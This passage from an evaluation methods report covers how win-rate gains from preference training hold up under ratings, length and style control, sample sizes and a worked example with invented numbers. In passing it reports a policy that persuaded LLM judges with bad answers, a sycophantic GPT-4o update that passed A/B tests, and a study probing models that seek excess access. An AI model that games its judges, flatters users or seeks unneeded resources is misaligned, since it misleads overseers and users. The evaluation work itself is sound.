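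If people will act on the answers, the outcome is a better measure than their opinion of the advice. An evaluator can check whether the purchase met the need, whether the repaired program still works a week later, or whether the student can solve the next problem alone. These outcomes take longer to collect than opinions. They also depend on more than the policy, so a fair test randomly assigns users to the trained policy or the starting model. Where real outcomes would be too slow or risky, an evaluator can simulate them, as in the shopping study, but the results are only as reliable as the simulation.

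Finally, someone should read a sample of the answers. If a fault appears in a share p of answers, the chance that n random answers include no example of it is (1 − p)^n. For a fault that affects 3% of answers, a sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of including no example. A fault as common as the one in the Meta and Yale study would show up in the first few answers.

Reading answers works less well for errors that take effort to find. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check answers can be misled just as their evaluators were. Readers should have the correct answer or source, and should see answers from the starting model mixed in without labels. The team also needs to decide in advance how it will respond if the readers object, because OpenAI's testers raised doubts before the release and OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B results.

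## Checking published win rates against a second format

Papers that report a win rate often also report results in a second format, sometimes only in an appendix, so a reader can compare the two without running new experiments. This check is weaker than the two-by-two test by Bansal and colleagues, because the second result usually comes from different prompts or a different judge. But it can show whether a gain appears only when a judge compares answers.

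### Early gains that also appeared in ratings

Two early OpenAI papers trained models on comparisons and also had people rate single answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. People preferred the summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

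Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave an overall 7 to 45% of the summaries from the larger policy, which has 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size and 23% of the human-written ones. The policy also scored higher than the supervised model on accuracy, coherence and, most clearly, coverage.

These ratings confirm the direction of the gain but not its size, because the share of perfect scores and the win rate are on different scales. To measure how much the gain shrinks, a reader would have to convert the ratings into wins, ties and losses. This is still possible because Stiennon and colleagues released their evaluation data in both formats.

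They also tested the policies on news articles, which none of the policies had trained on, using ratings alone.

| Model | Average length in characters | Overall rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, supervised | 138 | 4.26 |
| 1.3B, trained on comparisons | 166 | 4.86 |
| 6.7B, supervised | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B, trained on comparisons | 175 | 5.25 |

Some of this gain is due to length. The larger policy's summaries were 48 characters longer than the supervised model's. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher for the supervised model and 0.87 points higher for the policy. At those rates, length accounts for 0.18 to 0.42 points of the 0.84-point gain, or between a fifth and a half. The rest of the gain persisted in a new format and on a new kind of text.

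Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into comparisons. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. It also beat a supervised model of the same size, close to the one its training started from, in 73%. A model would score 50% against itself, so 73% is a gain of about 23 points.

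Labellers also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The paper shows these ratings only in charts and describes them as largely tracking the preferences. Two rival models, trained on public language tasks, also ranked below the supervised model in both formats. The gain also held when the criteria changed a little between training and evaluation. Labellers put helpfulness first when they judged training answers, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

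To check whether InstructGPT had only learned the tastes of particular people, the researchers hired labellers who had supplied no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. In a related test, reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. But both groups were making comparisons, so these tests varied the judges while keeping the format the same.

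Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained the policy against the first model and tested it with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the first model gave higher scores than the second. Both models learned from crowdworkers' choices between two responses, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes. The second model can therefore reveal errors specific to the first, but not a bias present throughout the comparisons.

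The first versions of InstructGPT also did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers greatly reduced these losses by mixing GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. Labellers liked the versions with and without this fix about equally, so the problem was visible only on the tests with known answers.

### Gains that nearly vanish on MT-Bench

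Later papers mostly replaced human evaluators with public benchmarks. These are the versions common in 2024.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Format | Judge | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Comparison | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Comparison | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Rating, 1 to 10 | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | None |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' own | Comparison | Users | Another model |

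*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports results on the first three. The method is similar to DPO but needs no frozen copy of the starting model. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, so longer answers get no automatic advantage. Each cell below gives the score before and after training. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
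|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 8.4 → 21.5 | 1.3 → 16.6 | 4.8 → 6.0 | 6.3 → 7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 6.2 → 22.0 | 3.3 → 23.4 | 5.2 → 6.6 | 6.6 → 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 → 32.1 | 12.6 → 21.0 | 6.2 → 6.6 | 7.5 → 7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 → 44.7 | 22.3 → 33.8 | 6.9 → 7.0 | 8.1 → 8.0 |

The gains on the two comparison benchmarks are large in every row. On MT-Bench, the two supervised models gain at least one point, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardly changes, and its score rises with one judge and falls with the other. Other training methods give similar results. All nine methods that Meng and colleagues applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its win rates on both comparison benchmarks. With GPT-4 as the MT-Bench judge, two of the nine resulting models scored higher than the starting model, one scored the same and six scored lower.

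Meng and colleagues reply that MT-Bench separates methods poorly because it has few questions and scores single answers. They suggest that small differences may be due to chance. A simple calculation supports this. If ratings vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 80 questions has a standard error of 0.22, and the difference between two independent averages has a standard error of about 0.32. A real gain of 0.3 points could easily go undetected. On AlpacaEval 2, by contrast, the raw win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose by 15.2 points, about eight standard errors.

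But the reply doesn't confirm the gain, because a benchmark too coarse to detect an improvement also can't show that the improvement exists in ratings. MT-Bench can detect some improvements, as the first two rows show, but it seems to stop detecting them when the starting model already scores about 8 out of 10, which is where a reader most needs it.

The preference pairs for the supervised models came from UltraFeedback, whose original judgments were ratings, while those for the Instruct models came from PairRM, a reward model that compares answers. The MT-Bench gains are large where the feedback began as ratings and tiny where it came from comparisons. A format effect would produce this pattern, but the Instruct models also had much less room to improve, which would produce it too.

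Meng and colleagues ran a further experiment that partly separates these explanations. They repeated the Llama-3-8B-Instruct runs with ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers one at a time. SimPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, but its MT-Bench scores stayed at 7.0 and 8.0. Across all nine methods, MT-Bench scores averaged 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than with PairRM. A larger change would be likely if the feedback format were the main reason for the missing gains. However, ArmoRM is also a better reward model in general, so even the small rise may be unrelated to format.

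The paper's other results are mixed. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with SimPO rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, so real users also preferred it, although Chatbot Arena also relies on comparisons between responses. But after SimPO, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell from 68.7% to 50.7%, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 51.7 to 60.7. Meng and colleagues suggest that a mismatch in GSM8K's prompt format may have contributed to the drop.

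Papers from 2025 and 2026, such as *Beyond Pairwise* and the study by Xia and colleagues, still mostly use comparison benchmarks. The experiments by Liu and colleagues are more useful to a sceptical reader because they also include rating benchmarks. Their policies all improved on the first turn of MT-Bench, so MT-Bench can still show gains in newer models.

Automatic rankings from comparison benchmarks also become much less reliable when the models perform similarly, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. A reported lead of one or two points therefore needs an error estimate in either format. The researchers also found that the judge that picks the better answer most often doesn't always produce the best ranking of models.

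### Do the judges' preferences track anything else?

When a paper has no ratings, a benchmark with known answers can serve as a second check. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) combined 19 such tests into SOS-Bench, which covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They measured how many points the scores of three Llama-3-8B models changed after DPO with UltraFeedback.

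| Supervised training data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

Arena-Hard scores rose and knowledge scores fell in every case. The instruction-following scores have margins of error of about 3.5 points, so none of the changes in them is clear. Safety improved noticeably in one case. The Arena-Hard column alone does not show that the model with the largest gain also lost some knowledge.

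These results show only that a win rate can't substitute for a knowledge test. The Arena-Hard gains may still be real, because UltraFeedback judges mostly rewarded helpful answers, and answers can become more helpful without any increase in the model's factual knowledge. Win rate and test accuracy also have different scales, so the gain of 22.8 in win rate can't be compared directly with the loss of 1.8 in accuracy.

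To find out what drives the verdicts, Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to score answers on five qualities as well as overall, then correlated the scores across models. Style correlated with the overall score at 0.999, completeness at 0.96, correctness at 0.88, safety at 0.73 and conciseness at 0.11. Because good models tend to be good at several things at once, these figures don't show how much weight a judge gives to style alone.

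An experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers changed one aspect of all of one model's answers and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell.

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, penalized a wrong fact far less than a sarcastic tone. Sarcasm affects every sentence, whereas one altered fact leaves most of the answer intact. Even so, a user who needs a correct answer is unlikely to consider the sarcasm worse. A current model might detect more of the errors.

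Feuer and colleagues also compared how benchmarks rank eight leading models. Arena-Hard's rankings correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with HELM's, two collections of tests with known answers. With eight models, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the difference from 0.81 is only suggestive. The researchers acknowledge that Arena-Hard was the only benchmark with an LLM judge they studied in detail, and others may behave differently.

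### Length control and style control

Some leaderboards try to remove known biases from comparisons by regression, a method that predates them. Stiennon and colleagues used logistic regression to predict people's choices from the identity of each model and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then estimated win rates for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the win rate of their larger policy by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model.

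Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied the same idea to an LLM judge. For each prompt x, they model the probability that the judge prefers the policy's answer to the opponent's:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

θ is the policy's general advantage over the opponent, and Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation s. Because tanh flattens out, increasing an already large length difference has little extra effect. The last term accounts for how hard each prompt is for the opponent. The length-controlled win rate is the prediction without the middle term, averaged over all prompts.

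Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 0.8 and the policy's answer to an average prompt is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The predicted chance of winning is σ(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 69%. Without the length term it is σ(0.2), or 55%, so most of the apparent lead came from length.

Correcting for length made a large difference on AlpacaEval. When Dubois and colleagues instructed GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. An older GPT-4 model that wrote short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

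Meng and colleagues' results show how longer answers can inflate a reported gain. CPO, one of their comparison methods, nearly doubled the length of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2. The raw win rate rose by 14.1 points, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 6.7. On Arena-Hard, whose scores had no length control, CPO came first of the nine methods with 22.6%, just ahead of SimPO with 21.0%. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, it was more than 8 points behind SimPO.

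Chatbot Arena introduced a broader correction, style control, in August 2024. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model that turns users' votes into scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k\right)$$

The s terms are the models' strengths, and each z is the normalized difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists). This regression estimates a single effect per feature from all the votes, while the AlpacaEval regression fits a separate length effect for each model. Length had by far the strongest effect.

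Neither correction can remove a bias that its formula leaves out. A confident tone, flattery or a plausible false claim can raise a win rate without adding headings or length. Regression can also remove too much. If longer answers win because they contain useful detail, it attributes part of that detail's effect to length. A developer could also exploit the regression by deliberately cutting short the answers on which a model does badly, so that it attributes the losses to their length. Dubois and colleagues limit the size of the length effect to discourage this.

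Correcting a comparison does not turn it into a second format either. Length-controlled AlpacaEval correlates highly with Chatbot Arena, which shows that an LLM judge and users rank models similarly when both compare answers. That correlation is not evidence about ratings, and it does not protect against a policy that has learned to persuade judges, such as the one in the Meta and Yale study that did well on Arena-Hard with bad answers.

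### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over a comparison leaderboard began on April 5, 2025, when Meta announced its Llama 4 models. Meta reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. The announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was a different model from the one developers could download.

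The Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the version's head-to-head contests, changed their submission rules and added the downloadable model to the leaderboard, where it first appeared in 32nd place. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants and denied a separate allegation that it had trained its models on test sets.

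Style control had given some warning by lowering the experimental version from second place to fifth, and the operators' early analysis was that style and tone had been an important factor. But a reader who relied on the corrected ranking would still have expected far too much of the downloadable model, which ranked 32nd. The gap between fifth and 32nd place doesn't measure what style control missed, because the two versions were different models and the experimental one may also have been better in ways that matter. Independent ratings of both versions on the same prompts, along with tests that have known answers, would have helped show whether it was.

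Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, kept the format in which users choose between two answers. Its rankings also depend on how the votes are combined. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) applied four ranking methods to the same Chatbot Arena votes, and the correlations between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.94.

### Questions to ask about a reported win rate

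- **What did the starting model score?** Without that figure, a win rate can't be turned into a gain.
- **What was the original training feedback?** A dataset of chosen and rejected answers may have begun as ratings, so the training method alone doesn't settle whether the evaluation is matched.
- **Is there a result in another format for both models?** Appendices and released data are worth searching. If the paper has only comparisons, its gain is untested in ratings.
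- **Could the second format have detected the gain?** A flat score means little if the benchmark has 80 prompts or the starting model is already near the top of the scale.
- **What else changed with the format?** A different judge, opponent, set of criteria or collection of prompts could explain a drop.
- **How long are the answers before and after training?** Both the raw and the length-controlled win rate should be available, since a large difference between them shows how much depends on length.
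- **What happened on tasks with known answers?** A fall in mathematics or factual knowledge can accompany a rising win rate.
- **Is the tested model the one that people can use?** The exact model name on the leaderboard should match the released version.

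## How to plan, run and report a cross-format evaluation

Evaluators who run their own tests can change the format and hold nearly everything else constant. The procedure below is this report's proposal, though most of its parts come from published work. It suits a developer who is about to train a policy and wants to know whether a gain in the training format will also appear in another format.

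### Seven steps

1. Write down what training uses for each of the five things that can match: the response form, criteria, judge, opponent and prompts. Trace the feedback back to the original judgments. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a drop came from the format.
2. Before training, choose a second format and a reference judge from a different model family than the policy and the training judge. The second format should have different weaknesses from the first, such as separate ratings for a policy trained on comparisons. Fix the main calculation and the decision rule at the same time, so that nobody can pick the more flattering format afterwards.
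3. Change only the response form. Both judge prompts should contain the same criteria, word for word, and the same instructions about length and about reasoning before the verdict. Only the request at the end differs, for a score or for a choice. Generate each answer once and use it in both formats, since fresh samples would add another source of difference.
4. Have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and record a tie if its choice changes. Report the tie rate in both formats, because ties shrink gains.
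5. Run a clearly stronger model through the same evaluation. Its gain over the starting model shows how strongly each format registers a real improvement.
6. Add tasks whose outcomes a program or an expert can verify, and have people read a random sample of answers. The two formats can share an error that neither would reveal.
7. Repeat the evaluation at several checkpoints, because a policy can pass its best point long before training ends.

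The judge prompts will need trial runs, which should use different items from the final test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, calls using the same items for tuning and testing one of the most common and consequential mistakes in tuning a test. It suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning as a starting point, but adds that the absolute number matters more than the percentage. A couple of hundred tuning items should be enough to finalize two judge prompts.

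The record in step 1 should also include the policy's generation settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Kaplan then tested whether the model would seek more access or resources than a task needed. With three-quarters of the training answers harmful, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. Two LLM judges, one labelling the answers and the other rating them from 1 to 7, agreed on this. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often. Adding a second response format did not reveal this change, but changing a generation setting did, so the evaluator should test the policy with the settings that users will have.

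For step 7, 300 fixed prompts per checkpoint may be enough to show a large change. Mahmoud and colleagues used that many every 25 training steps, and Yang and colleagues graded their policies every 20 steps. Yang and colleagues argue that whether the training judge's and the stronger judge's curves rise or fall is more informative than the gap between them. A constant bias in a judge shifts every checkpoint's score by the same amount, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises, but a bias that grows as the policy changes could.

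Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to find promising checkpoints without a judge. They sampled answers while the policy could see the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the reference panel's peak. The method applies only to rubric training, and it can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

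### A known improvement and a known zero

Suppose a policy gains 12 points by comparison and 3 by rating. Ratings may register every improvement weakly, or they may miss this policy's improvement in particular. A stronger model helps to separate the two explanations. For each format, the evaluator divides the policy's gain by the stronger model's:

$$\text{scaled gain} = \frac{w_{\text{policy}} - w_{\text{start}}}{w_{\text{stronger}} - w_{\text{start}}}$$

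If a format shrinks both gains by the same factor, the factor cancels and the scaled gain doesn't change. Unlike the tie correction, the scaled gain doesn't require an assumption about which prompts end in ties, because the stronger model's answers go through the same judge and also produce ties. It does assume that the two improvements are of a similar kind.

Kaplan's study is the closest published precedent for this control, though it degraded models by known amounts instead of improving them. A larger model from the policy's family is a natural choice if tests with known answers confirm that it is better. It should beat the starting model by a moderate margin, because if it wins 95% of the time, the scale has little room above it and becomes unreliable.

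The stronger model should also write answers of about the same length as the starting model's. Otherwise its gain by comparison may include a reward for length, which would make the policy's scaled gain by comparison too low and could hide a real difference between the formats. A second control, which avoids most of this problem, is to find starting-model answers with a wrong fact, correct only that fact, and measure the resulting gain in each format.

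The evaluation also needs a comparison in which the true difference is zero. Kaplan sampled every model twice and compared the two samples, which typically differed by about 3 points on the main set of questions. The 95% intervals excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance. An evaluator can do the same with two samples from the starting model. A third set of answers, made by rewriting the starting model's answers to sound more confident, would show how much style alone raises the score in each format.

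Results can also vary within a single format. To measure this variation, evaluators can reword the rating prompt and run it again. A difference between ratings and comparisons is only informative if it is clearly larger than the difference between the two wordings.

### How many prompts

The required number of prompts depends on how much the result varies from one prompt to the next. Let s be 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With a comparison-trained policy P and a rating-trained policy Q, each prompt i gives one value for the format interaction:

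$$D_i = (s_{P,c,i} - s_{Q,c,i}) - (s_{P,r,i} - s_{Q,r,i})$$

The interaction is the average of these values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. To detect an interaction of size δ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs

$$N = \left(\frac{2.8 \times \mathrm{SD}(D)}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. For 90% power, Kaplan multiplies the smallest detectable effect by 1.16, so detecting the same effect as before takes about a third more prompts.

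A score has a standard deviation of about 0.42 when the win rate is near 50% and 30% of prompts end in ties. If the four scores are independent, SD(D) is twice that, or 0.84. Detecting an interaction of 6.6 points, the size Bansal and colleagues found, then takes (2.8 × 0.84 / 0.066)², or about 1,270 prompts.

In practice the four scores are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ.

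| Interaction to detect | Prompts, independent scores | Prompts, correlations of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 550 | 280 |
| 6.6 points | 1,270 | 640 |
| 5 points | 2,210 | 1,110 |
| 3 points | 6,150 | 3,070 |

If the scores were independent, the 553 prompts in the original study were enough to reliably detect an interaction of 10 points, but not the 6.6 points it found. An evaluator can estimate SD(D) from a pilot with 100 or 200 prompts instead of guessing the correlations.

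Formulas of this kind work well on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) took three pairs of models from a public leaderboard, calculated how many prompts each comparison needed for 80% power, and drew 1,000 samples of that size. The tests detected the difference 79.6% to 82.7% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for paired and clustered scores. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can estimate the sample size by simulation when two models tend to do poorly on the same items.

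The evaluator can get an interval for the interaction by bootstrapping over prompts. Each round draws N prompts with replacement, keeps all the scores for a drawn prompt together, and recalculates the interaction. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares judging formats this way. It also reports how large an effect it could have missed, as every report of a null result should. One of its comparisons had a standard error of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.033 or more.

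Related prompts should be resampled as a group. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and resampled whole questions, because the six answers to one question are not independent. The bootstrap is also a poor choice for small tests. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items.

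Resampling prompts gives an interval for accuracy on similar prompts, beyond the ones in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls accuracy on this wider set generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from accuracy on a fixed benchmark, which has a narrower interval. Sampling several answers to each prompt also improves precision, but it can't make up for a small or narrow set of prompts.

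An interval over prompts describes only the particular policies that the developer trained, however many prompts it includes. To claim that comparison training causes the difference, the developer would have to repeat the training with several random seeds in each format and check that the interaction recurs.

### Using human labels to correct the judge

Adding prompts makes the judge's average score more precise but doesn't remove its bias. Arawjo warns that researchers often check an LLM judge on a small human-labelled sample, report high agreement, and then run their statistical tests on the judge's scores alone. In simulations with scores on a short scale, this practice produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a consistent judge's scores have little random noise to obscure a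 small bias, so the bias looks like a significant effect.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses the human labels to correct the judge's result. In the simplest version, the evaluator starts with the judge's result on all prompts and adds the human result minus the judge's result, both measured on the labelled prompts. If the judge finds a gain of 12 points on all prompts and 13 on the labelled ones, where people find 11, the corrected gain is 12 + (11 − 13) = 10 points. Refined versions give the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people.

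The benefit depends on the squared correlation, ρ², between the judge's scores and the human ones. With n labelled prompts out of N, the labels are worth

$$\frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

With 150 labels among 1,300 prompts and ρ² = 0.4, the effective sample size is about 230, so the judge's scores add the equivalent of 80 labelled prompts. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least about 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. For a gain, the relevant correlation is between the change in the judge's ratings and the change in people's ratings on each prompt, which may be lower than their agreement on single answers.

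The labelled prompts need to be a random sample, because the correction will be biased if people label the answers that look most interesting. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 labels, but a useful correction to a gain of a few points will need hundreds.

### What the judging costs

Suppose the evaluation uses 1,300 prompts and compares five sets of answers with a fixed opponent's: two sampled from the starting model, one from each of two trained policies and one from a stronger model. The evaluator also tests four earlier checkpoints of each policy on 300 of the prompts. The instructions and the user's prompt take 500 tokens, each answer takes 500, and the judge writes 200.

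Yang and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge in their 2026 study, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the judging costs about $195.

| Judgments | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the five sets and the opponent | 7,800 | $46.80 |
| Comparisons of the five sets with the opponent, in both orders | 13,000 | $97.50 |
| Ratings of earlier checkpoints | 2,400 | $14.40 |
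| Comparisons of earlier checkpoints, in both orders | 4,800 | $36.00 |
| Total | 28,000 | $194.70 |

The total would be about $9 with GPT-4o-mini, their training judge. If the judge wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the Sonnet total would be about $950.

Human labels cost much more than a model judge's. Labeling 150 prompts for the starting model and one policy in both formats takes 300 comparisons and 450 ratings of individual answers. At five minutes per judgment and $30 an hour, that is 62.5 hours and $1,875. An evaluator on a tight budget should therefore spend less on the earlier checkpoints or shorten the judge's reasoning before cutting the human sample.

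Money for LLM judging is usually better spent on more prompts than on a more consistent judge. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. These figures only cover noise, so a judge with less bias may still be worth its price.

### When the formats disagree

One option is to trust the format closest to real use, such as ratings for most chatbots, which show one answer at a time, or comparisons for a writing tool that offers two drafts. The international guidance similarly recommends matching a model's conditions of use as far as practical. But a realistic format can still show false gains, as OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

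Using the more sensitive format can also make sense, because a test that can't detect small improvements will miss most of what a round of training achieves. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 compared pairs it had rated equally. It was right 66% of the time when the reference scores were close and 94% when they were far apart, so its comparisons reflected real differences in quality. However, a confident tone can affect the results of a sensitive format just as easily as quality can.

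Outcomes are arguably the closest measure of what the developer wants, because whether a program is correct or a purchase is suitable doesn't depend on how a judge was questioned. But tasks with verifiable outcomes may differ from most of what users ask, and the international guidance warns that automated scoring can push evaluators toward whatever a machine can score easily. For example, an outcome check on mathematics problems provides little evidence of how well a policy drafts condolence letters.

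The evaluator should rely on verifiable outcomes first when the tasks resemble the intended use. These outcomes can also help the evaluator choose between the formats. The evaluator takes pairs of answers from the trained policy, one right and one wrong, and counts how often each format favours the right one. On similar prompts without verifiable outcomes, the evaluator should put more trust in the more accurate format. If there are no suitable outcomes, the safest claim is the smaller of the two scaled gains.

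| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The stronger model shows no clear gain in the second format | Treat the policy's gain as untested there, and try a finer scale or more prompts |
| The scaled gains are close, with a narrow interval around their difference | Report both gains and treat the drop as a property of the format |
| One scaled gain is clearly smaller | Claim only the smaller gain, and release the policy only if outcomes improve |
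| The policy does clearly worse than its starting model in one format | Hold the release until outcomes or human readers explain the loss |

The evaluator should set in advance how small a difference between two gains counts as "close". Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. If the difference between two gains is 1 point with a 90% interval from −2 to 4, the bound is 4 points. A developer who cares about 3-point differences can't call those gains equal, even though the interval includes zero.

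### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer uses comparisons to train a policy for a chatbot that shows users one answer at a time. Before training, the developer writes a plan that specifies ratings as the second format and uses the decision table above.

| | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Response form | Comparison | Comparison, and rating from 1 to 10 |
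| Criteria | Accuracy, completeness and clarity | Same text in both formats |
| Judge | Reward model fitted to one LLM's choices | LLM from another family |
| Opponent | None | One older model |
| Prompts | 20,000 user questions | 1,300 new questions from the same source |

The results below include 95% intervals in brackets, calculated assuming that each score has a standard deviation of 0.42 and a correlation of 0.5 with the other scores on the same prompt.

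| Result | By comparison | By rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's win rate | 40% | 42% |
| Policy's win rate | 52% | 45% |
| Stronger model's win rate | 60% | 52% |
| Policy's gain, in points | 12 (9.7 to 14.3) | 3 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Stronger model's gain, in points | 20 (17.7 to 22.3) | 10 (7.7 to 12.3) |
| Scaled gain | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Policy's tie rate | 18% | 37% |
| Difference between two samples of the starting model, in points | 1 (−1.3 to 3.3) | 0 (−2.3 to 2.3) |
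| Policy's gain after correction with 150 human-labelled prompts, in points | 10 (4 to 16) | 2 (−4 to 8) |

The stronger model gains half as much by rating as by comparison, so a policy with a similar kind of improvement should gain about 6 points by rating, but this policy gains 3. Based on ties alone, the expected gain would have been about 9 points, so the stronger model's results show that ratings compress improvements by more than ties can explain.

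The scaled gains differ by 0.30, with an interval from about 0.07 to 0.53, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. The policy has probably improved more in what comparisons reward than in what ratings reward. This doesn't show which format is right. The policy might have added useful detail that ratings don't capture, or padding that helps it in comparisons. Its answers have grown from 210 words to 290, which fits either explanation.

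The developer also tests all three models on 1,000 user questions with verified answers. The starting model gets 61% right, the policy 62% and the stronger model 70%. The stronger model's 9-point gain shows that the check can detect an improvement. The policy gains 1 point, with an interval from −1.5 to 3.5.

One scaled gain is clearly smaller and outcomes have not clearly improved, so under the third rule the developer keeps the starting model in use. The human labels support the same decision, because people prefer the policy when they compare answers, but their ratings are consistent with either a gain or a loss. A developer who had trained only for a more pleasant tone could reasonably have chosen a different rule, but would have had to write it into the plan before seeing the results.

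Settling the question with more human labels would be expensive. Without help from the judge, it would take about 1,540 labelled prompts to have 80% power to detect a 3-point gain by rating. Verified questions are cheaper because a program can grade them. The developer also has an earlier checkpoint, from step 200, that gained 9 points by comparison and 4 by rating on 300 prompts. The intervals on those gains are about ±5 points, so the evidence that this checkpoint is better by rating is very weak. Still, running it on all 1,300 prompts and the verified questions costs little and is the sensible next test.

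The public report should include both tables, the outcome results and the reason for the decision. Its headline could be "An LLM judge and human evaluators preferred the new policy in comparisons. Ratings showed a smaller gain, and accuracy on verified questions did not clearly change."

### Official guidance and laboratories' reports

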